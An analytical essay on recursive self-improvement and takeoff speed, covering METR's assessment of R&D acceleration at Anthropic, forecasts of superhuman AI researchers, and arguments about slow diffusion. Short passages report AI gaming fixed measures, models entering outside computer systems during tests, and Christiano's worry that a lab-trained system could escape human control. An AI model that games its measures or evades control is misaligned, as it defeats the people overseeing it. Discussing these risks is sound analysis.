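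Naam's reason is that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. AI companies have added researchers and computing power very quickly, and progress has been fast but fairly steady. As ideas get harder to find, companies may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing. Large figures for AI's contribution would then correspond to much smaller gains in capability. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has. He also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the subject needs better data.

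His argument is serious because anyone estimating r has to use the same history of rising effort and steady progress. But r is hard to estimate from that history because research staff, computing power and data all grew together, and the estimate depends on how much of the progress one attributes to each.

### Whether experiments hold research back

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A company whose AI systems did a thousand times as much thinking could not run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, the model of AI progress is wrong at the step where research speed doubles.

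Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It makes the pace of AI research proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>

where labour is the amount of research work and compute is computing power. Doubling the labour on a fixed set of chips then speeds up research by a factor of only 1.46. Putting this into the feedback model changes the ratio between successive doublings to 2<sup>1/r − 0.55</sup>, and the threshold for an explosion rises from r = 1 to about r = 1.8. Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 falls below the new threshold, and each doubling would take about 22% longer than the one before. At r = 2 there would still be an explosion, but five doublings would take 28 months instead of 17.

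This adjustment is right only if the estimate of r leaves out the scarcity of experiments. An estimate based on the historical record may already partly reflect that scarcity, in which case the adjustment would count it twice.

People who expect an explosion answer first that the supply of chips isn't fixed. Kwa says that computing power for AI is tripling every year, which under the same rule makes research about 1.6 times faster each year, even without better software. They also answer that better software gets more out of each chip, through experiments that need less computing power and better choices about which to run. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this mechanism in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), but he doubts that such a loop would run for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data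 before it stalled.

The rule of thumb may also overstate how much extra labour would add to progress. It assumes that more thinking always produces somewhat more progress, however scarce chips are, whereas in a weak-links model extra thinking would eventually add nothing. The two kinds of model predict similar results for small increases in labour and very different results for enormous ones, and nobody has data from a laboratory with a thousand times more thinking per chip than today's.

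### Faster tasks and faster progress

The most common mistake in estimating the speed of AI progress is to assume that when tasks speed up, progress speeds up by the same amount. Kwa's work on Anthropic's code shows how large this error can be. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but this doesn't show that its AI was improving eight times as fast.

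Coding is only part of a researcher's job, though. Kwa assumes that it used to take half of their time and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under a standard production function, eight times the code then gives 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times the research output per person. Research also depends on compute, and applying the rule for labour and compute gives 2.8<sup>0.55</sup>, so eight times the code makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

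The 2.8 figure stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code, and researchers still have plenty of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, and the speed-up per hour was smaller than the eightfold increase suggests.

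The estimate is more sensitive to how useful the code is. AI may write more lines to do the same job, and researchers may ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa corrects for long-winded code with a rough figure from an earlier trial and allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code. He then gets a researcher output of 1.8 to 2.1 times the old level, though his central guess is about 2.5 times. The figure would be higher if AI also helped researchers read, plan and write, which seems likely.

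Asking people how much AI helps them doesn't avoid the problem. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. So many programmers refused to work without AI that the results were unreliable and probably underestimated how much AI helped. The first trial is therefore out of date as a measure of the tools, but it is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) concluded in a May review that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk.

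In a September 2026 note, Narayanan separates several things that people confuse. Delegating a task to AI is different from automating it, and automating tasks is different from automating the process they belong to. An automated process need not bring faster progress, faster progress need not be recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement need not bring an intelligence explosion. He was responding to a chart from Anthropic. According to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the company reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The rise is steep, but it measures who does the work rather than how fast AI improves. OpenAI's figures are an even less direct measure of progress. Over one summer, the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using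 about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day to more than $7,000 worth, but these figures don't measure what the researchers achieved with them.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

A better test is to measure the capability of successive models and see whether it is rising faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

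METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous period, which began in March 2024 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave METR ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models scored worse than they deserved, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

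METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI's contribution is therefore smaller than the headline figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation with the figure for all developers gives 1.3 times.

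Outsiders can't check the most important parts of METR's assessment. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that finding but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

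Salvaggio is suspicious of the whole exercise. He describes METR as having close ties to the industry, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but anyone who relies on the 80% figure is relying on METR's judgement.

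The public evidence alone gives weaker support for METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with no change in the rate before or after. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including Anthropic's internal models. The difference between a jump and a lasting acceleration matters because a jump can come from one good idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented reasoning models, so that acceleration was not evidence of AI improving itself.

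Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. While AI is taking over research from people, the total amount of research rises unusually quickly, so progress would speed up for a time at any value of r. Afterwards, the extra pace would fade as ideas became harder to find if r is below 1, but would keep growing if r is above 1. One year of data from one company is not yet enough to distinguish the two cases.

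METR found that the loop is incomplete because AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life". The measurements also cover well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely they track broader real-world ability.

### From double the pace to tenfold labour

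Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress is a much bigger achievement than it sounds. She reverses Kwa's calculation, starting with the pace of progress and inferring how much faster the researchers must be working.

A model's capability depends on how much computing power went into training it and how efficiently the software used that power. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth in capability. If that growth doubles while training compute grows as before, software's contribution must rise from half of the old growth rate to one and a half times that rate, so software must improve three times as fast as before. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about how much of the acceleration is real and due to AI.

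Better software takes chips for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Doubling or tripling the pace of research would therefore take four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months at the higher pace, keeping it up takes even more labour. She roughly estimates that labour would have to rise tenfold, but stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

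Tenfold labour here means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, talking and working for each day that passes outside, not that there are ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had used the same measure, called serial labour acceleration, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain. It judged even a fourfold acceleration very unlikely at the time.

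The tenfold figure's agreement with the staff's reports is less reassuring than it looks, given METR's own findings about self-reports. The calculation also magnifies any error in its starting point. If AI has raised the pace to only 1.3 times the old rate, the same steps (before the allowance for harder ideas) give a little over two to nearly three times the labour. Kwa's formula requires only about 3.5 times the labour to double the pace of research. Much of the difference comes from Cotra's separate steps for training compute and for ideas getting harder.

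Her reasoning gives some reason to doubt that chips strictly limit research. If they did, extra labour could not have doubled the pace without a faster supply of chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so either AI has found better ways to use the computing power available for experiments, or extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of it. This conclusion depends on METR's attribution, which the redactions leave open to doubt.

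Cotra then extrapolates that better AI would speed up researchers further, which would bring still better AI. If this acceleration compounds, a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year. The projection assumes that each gain in AI speeds up research by enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether people remain the bottleneck

Narayanan expects the pace of AI progress to keep depending on people. AI can take on any task that someone understands well enough to specify, but people are still needed for the essential, hard-to-formalise work between tasks, such as deciding what to try next or noticing that a result answers the wrong question. He predicts no sudden change even if AI does every definable task.

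Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would rise dramatically and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams that have since reached that point ship somewhat faster but still need engineers, and it remains unclear whether software has got much better for users. Narayanan admits that AI research may not follow the same pattern, but he thinks we should expect it to by default.

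He also describes what he calls the "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. People end up optimising for productivity because it is easy to see, whereas real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may converge on similar ideas.

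Patel, who until recently expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by running it, whereas mathematicians mostly want understanding, which even a large number of proofs only partly provides. Trying enormous numbers of combinations of known ideas would therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. As an example, Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

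*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses the main difficulty for Patel's argument, which is that somebody has to decide what counts as better. Cindy Wu, a critic, thinks that turning vague goals into measures an AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also commissioned a study of progress since 2019 in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Better data explained more of that progress than better architectures did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in the subjects concerned.

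This answers the part of Wu's objection about data better than the part about measures. An AI can raise its score on a fixed test without improving at the skills the test is meant to measure, and this becomes more likely as more effort goes into raising the score. METR's figures don't settle this, because they also come from tasks with clear answers. They are good evidence that AI speeds up progress on such tasks, but Narayanan could accept them and still expect the work that nobody can specify to delay everything else.

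In *What will be left for us to work on?*, however, Narayanan (2026) defends treating AI as a normal technology unless a future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, arrives. He thinks a human bottleneck is also desirable because it keeps people in control, and he would rather have governments regulate a fully closed research loop than limit computing power. So he doesn't regard the bottleneck as permanent. Companies could try to remove it, and competition gives them a reason to. Even then, he expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to slow the spread of AI's effects.

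### Forecasts of an explosion

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of a very rapid takeoff, which many readers had thought far too fast.

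The forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Such an AI would be close to a superintelligence, though it might be only slightly better than the experts.

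Several methods lie behind these dates:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

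The agreement among the four forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they draw on METR's assessment and on data from Anthropic, much of it about the same company over the same year. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version gave a probability below 4% to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November 2026. The forecast keeps only the runs that happened to match, so it relies on unlikely runs of a model whose builders acknowledge they don't yet know why it was wrong. The simple extrapolations avoid that problem, but they assume that trends only a year or so old will continue.

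The surprise is still informative. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In September, Naam based his case partly on the absence of any sign of acceleration, but METR's assessment six weeks later removed much of the support for that observation. Naam's calculation of the loop's strength depends less on that observation, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a burst of faster progress.

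Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, is cautious about the general mood because he thinks the competitive culture around the leading laboratories amplifies every concern about AI. He recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. His earlier essay accepted that AI self-improvement is real and would bring a year or more of rapid progress, but denied that this leads to a fast takeoff.

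In Patel's conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the two estimated how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's estimate is around 20% (he said 10% to 20% during the conversation), and Kokotajlo's is more than 50%. Both accept that AI already helps with AI research. They differ mainly on whether software can keep improving itself on a fixed pool of chips, that is, whether r stays above the threshold once one allows for experiments. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

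Erdil's one-in-five chance within about two years is high for an event of this size, even though people cite him as the sceptic, and the two men agreed that their views are not hugely different. The next year should help show who is right. If the pace of progress settles near twice the old rate, or falls back as ideas get harder to find, that would support Erdil and Naam. If the pace keeps rising after AI has taken over most of the research, and faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the rise, it would be hard to argue that r is below the threshold.

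## Estimating how soon new capability changes the world

If an AI company finished training a superintelligence tonight, hospitals, farms and armies would run tomorrow much as they did today. Before the system could change them, somebody would normally have to build products around it, and people would have to adopt those products and reorganise their work. Critics of the argument from large effects think this will take decades, however fast capability rises in the laboratory.

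### The case for slow diffusion

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the innovation that turns methods into products, and both of these from diffusion. Narayanan's 2025 slides divide diffusion again, into early adoption and a later stage of adaptation:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
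| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | A product has to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn to use it well and safely |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

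The stages can be decades apart. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew the right arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to find it by experiment.

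AI products also improve through use, which can take a long time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for further improvements. This took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let half-trained cars practise on millions of roads. According to Prospect magazine's account of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, AI systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed when hospitals used them.

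Narayanan attributes much of this to the consequences of errors. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, he contrasts AI tools that write research reports with AI agents that shop on the web. The research tools have been more useful because a flawed report does little harm, while a wrong purchase costs money. Much of what an organisation knows has also never been written down, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry, or even each firm, and many firms won't want to share what it learns.

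Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because the slow steps happen outside the laboratory. Some readers became more sympathetic to their view in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says these readers may have missed the point, since the view predicts slow effects even when models improve quickly. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before therefore doesn't refute the view.

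Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but this doesn't show that they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. They concede that one old source of delay has gone. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to buy a computer first, and computer prices fell slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that removing this step has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster.

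In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan also reported that his team had tested models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70% of tasks is very useful if it is always the same 70%, but if it fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, someone has to supervise all of them. Narayanan concluded that today's models could already transform the economy, and that people would take perhaps a couple of decades to remove the barriers even if the models never improved again.

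By November, Narayanan and Kapoor had helped found a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Its founding essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), argues that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI capability will. So rapid progress in 2026 did not change their main claim. But according to a footnote in the 2025 guide, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the argument holds despite any speed-up in AI methods, because self-improvement inside the laboratory would make no difference if all the important limits were outside it.

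If a technology spreads slowly, people could correct its faults while few of them depend on it, which may improve their chances of survival.

### Sorting effects by what limits them

An estimate of "decades" averages over very different effects. It is more useful to take one effect at a time, list every step needed to get from the new capability to that effect, and ask which steps would still take time if thinking were free and instant. Three cases from 2026 show how much the answers vary.

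Some effects need only software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Hardly anything outside the computer could slow this down, because the old program already defined what the new one should do and engineers can check a port by running tests. Most software work is less self-contained. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI cut the time for that third to zero and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish only 1.5 times as fast.

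Other effects need a government's permission. In November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo had found that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state could withdraw Waymo's access to freeways in a day, despite the cars' good average safety record.

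A more capable driver would presumably have recognised the closure, so better AI would remove some of this delay, but regulators would still need proof that it was safe. Human drivers in America have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a new system were no safer than that, its chance of driving N hundred million miles without a fatal crash would be about e<sup>−N</sup>, which falls below 5% when N reaches 3. A regulator who wanted to be 95% confident, from road experience alone, that the system was safer than people would therefore have to wait for 300 million miles without a fatal crash, even if the system were perfect. A large fleet could cover that distance quickly, but the regulator would have to allow it on the roads before having that evidence.

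The time that physical processes and clinical trials take is the hardest limit to remove. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026, the company announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Doctors have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait to see how their lungs change, which takes time however capable the drug designer is.

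Harmful effects can be sorted the same way. A cyberattack is mostly software, but releasing an engineered disease also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, each of which takes time and may attract attention. How quickly AI spreads through the economy is a poor guide to how long either would take.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Take a project that lasts ten years, with two years of design followed by eight years of trials. If AI makes design ten times as fast, two years become 0.2 and the project still takes 8.2 years. In general, if a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the new duration is

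old duration × (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is 0.2 and s is 10. The table shows what happens when other parts of the project change.

| Change | Design | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Design ten times as fast | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| Design instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Trials twice as fast, design unchanged | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
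| Design ten times as fast, trials twice as fast | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 | 2.38 |

Halving the trials saves four years, while even infinitely fast design would save only two. Going from design that is ten times as fast to design that is a hundred times as fast saves only about nine more weeks. For a project like this, estimating how intelligent the designer is barely helps us predict the finishing date, whereas a small change in how trials work affects that date a great deal.

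The arithmetic is easy to misuse, though, because it counts only the time saved on design. Better thinking may also produce a drug that is more likely to work. Suppose that one candidate in five succeeds and a company tries them one after another, taking an average of five attempts, or 50 years. If AI makes design ten times as fast and also raises the success rate to one in two, the average falls to two attempts of 8.2 years each, or 16.4 years. The overall speed-up is then about threefold, even though each trial takes as long as before. The true gain would be smaller, since many candidates fail early in their trials and companies test several at once.

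A long trial also doesn't limit how many drugs are eventually approved. If AI designs ten times as many good candidates and there are enough patients and hospitals to test them side by side, the first approvals still come after 8.2 years, but then ten times as many drugs are approved each year. This kind of bottleneck delays a superintelligence's effects without reducing their eventual size. Someone who saw few changes in the first eight years could easily assume, wrongly, that the ninth would also bring few.

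### Use inside the laboratory

People who expect fast effects reply first that one important use of AI, AI research, needs no public adoption. An AI company can use its own models for this research without waiting for customers, regulators or a redesigned factory. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic did not depend on how many people outside the company used Claude. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano naming the automation of AI development as his main short-term worry.

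Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because they distinguish capability from effects. A superintelligence in a data centre would still need products, permission and time before it changed anything else. But the reply does weaken the comfort that people take from slow diffusion. Suppose capability doubles every six months, and the AI in ordinary use is three years behind the best AI in the laboratory. The best system is then six doublings ahead, or 64 times as capable. With a five-year lag, it is about 1,000 times as capable.

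In this case, courts, hospitals and regulators would be learning gradually, but about the older system. How much that experience would help depends on whether the newer system failed in the same ways. Slow diffusion protects people most when capability is also rising slowly, but it doesn't guarantee that capability will rise slowly.

### Whether AI could do the adopting

A superintelligence could also do much of the work of adoption, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. An AI system that could do any office job could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, interview employees about how they work, plan the new workflow and train the staff. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, and a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly all of this skilled work.

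The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, treats this as the central disagreement, arguing that if AI can learn to do everything people do, it can also learn to manage other AI systems. The blogger describes a simple method in which a company pays enough people to let it record them doing a task, then uses the recordings to train its next model. The recordings would capture some unwritten knowledge, though they would show what people did more clearly than why.

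AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it can help with its own adoption. Suppose a technology would normally take 20 years to spread through an industry, with 15 years spent on redesign, training and building the necessary software, and five on legal changes and winning people's trust. If AI did the first part ten times as fast and the second part was unchanged, the total would fall to 6.5 years. The split is invented, and nobody has measured it for AI. But the example shows why historical averages are poor guides to how fast such a technology will spread. New firms might move faster still, because they would have no old workflow to replace.

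AI systems would still need people's permission and trust. Narayanan considers a future in which AI systems own and run companies dystopian even if the systems are aligned, and he wants governments to prevent it. His view gives people a reason to keep such decisions for themselves, but it doesn't show that they will. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress towards something that could run a whole company without human input. On that reading, slow diffusion would delay the handover to AI more than it would limit it.

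A firm facing strong competition may adopt a new system quickly, while a court or hospital may take much longer. The reply is therefore most convincing for commercial software and least convincing where the law requires a person to take responsibility, though someone would have to keep enforcing that law.

### Learning from real-world experience

The strongest part of the diffusion argument may be the claim in Narayanan's slides that "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." Nobody becomes a good surgeon or negotiator by reading, and AI companies have little data on how people do most jobs. If a system has to practise in thousands of real workplaces before it can do their work, AI would have to be in wide use before it could become superintelligent in the full sense, and people would see it coming.

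Christiano disagrees. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He thinks such a system would learn well from real-world experience once it had some.

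The idea is that learning is itself a skill, which a system can practise on artificial tasks. A capable person who joins an unfamiliar firm becomes useful within months by asking questions and trying things, without decades of data about the firm. A system that learned as efficiently would start with far more background knowledge, and its copies could learn in parallel. If 1,000 copies each spent the same week in a different office and could combine what they learned, they would gain about 19 years of experience. In her debate with Narayanan, Cotra raised the related possibility that skills learned where data is easy to collect might transfer to areas where it isn't.

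Present systems are a long way from this. Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, has argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on a discussion among three AI researchers, describes one technical obstacle. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that a model given repeated small updates for one company or task begins to lose its general abilities after a few hundred of them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Updates by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, do less damage but also add little new knowledge.

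The loop is already getting shorter in some areas. O'Neill said the makers of Composer, a coding model, test an updated version every five hours and release it if it does better than the old one. All three researchers expected the gap between new models to shrink from months to days and eventually hours. But coding is the easiest field to do this in, because a computer can check much of the result. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra thought that if there was no explosion of superintelligence by 2036, the most likely reason would be a lasting gap between simulation and reality, with AI excelling on every benchmark but still failing to penetrate the real world.

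Faster learning would also leave each mistake just as harmful. A system that needs ten attempts instead of ten thousand can learn to negotiate a contract after losing a few deals, but it may still be unacceptable for it to learn surgery on ten patients. So even if Christiano is right about learning, the need for practice would still limit progress where mistakes are dangerous and simulations are poor. His argument does undermine the more general claim that superintelligence requires wide deployment first.

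People can test this before a superintelligence exists. Researchers could put a new model into an unfamiliar workplace and measure how much it improves over a month without its developer retraining it. Large gains across many kinds of work would be a reason to considerably shorten estimates of how long diffusion will take, even if few firms were using the model yet.

### Effects that nobody decides to deploy

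Diffusion theory describes how people choose to use a technology, but some effects don't depend on that choice. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), where they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of slow effects on jobs but was much more worried about misuse. They explain that their diffusion argument is about the labour market and does not cover attackers, who can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. For misuse, they argue instead that defenders can prepare and will have access to similar tools.

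The gradual-deployment reply therefore only partly answers the question of survival. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks delays the benefits of AI and the harms of depending on it, but it doesn't delay attacks on these institutions. It may make attacks easier if attackers adopt AI faster than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan also think that models anyone can download are at most months behind the best ones, so attackers wouldn't have to wait long for similar capabilities.

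A developer's decision to hold a system back may also fail. Christiano thinks that if a developer delayed the release of a very powerful system for safety reasons, there is a good chance it would leak or be stolen. In 2026, models from several companies entered real outside computer systems during tests. A system can therefore act on the world before its public release. How much harm would follow is a separate question, and anything that needs factories, laboratories or many human helpers would still take time.

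### Mistakes in forecasting the spread

The adoption of today's tools may be a poor forecast for systems that could act alone, although people often use it as one. Most of the AI people used in September 2026 needed someone to tell it what to do and check the result. Adoption was also still modest. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) reports that he could easily have gone without thinking about AI during a few weeks off for his wedding. He calls it "still a rounding error in everyday life", which was a fair description at the time, and thinks the revolution now under way could take a century.

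The change from systems that need a supervisor to systems that don't could be abrupt, because a tiny improvement in reliability at each step can make a large difference over a long job. Suppose that a job takes 100 steps, that a single uncorrected error ruins it, and that errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job properly only 37% of the time, so a person has to watch it. At 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 99% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real systems can notice and correct some of their errors. Narayanan's finding that reliability has risen slowly is a reason to expect this change later, but adoption might not stay smooth when the change comes.

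The opposite error is to assume that a superintelligence could remove every delay. Kapoor and colleagues criticise this assumption, but they also criticise people who name a bottleneck and stop there. In their view, someone who points out that clinical trials take years should go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

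That means dividing each delay into parts. Suppose the eight years of trials in the ten-year project consist of two years recruiting patients, four years observing them, and two years of paperwork and official review. AI might help make recruitment, paperwork and review ten times as fast, if governments allowed it. With design also ten times as fast, the project would take 4.6 years, four of them spent on observation. Researchers could shorten the observation if they found an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicted how patients would fare. But to learn whether the sign was reliable, they would first need results from patients observed for the full period. Old records might supply those results for a familiar disease and a familiar kind of drug. For a new kind of drug, researchers would probably have to wait the four years at least once.

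## Working out what can be predicted

Someone could know how big a change will be and when it will come without knowing what it will be. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the best-known case that people can't foresee what follows the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls that arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

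Vernor Vinge had first met the problem when writing fiction. LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, quotes his account of trying to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't invent the thoughts of a character much cleverer than the author. Alignment Forum's *Event Horizon Thesis* applies the same reasoning to the future, arguing that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself.

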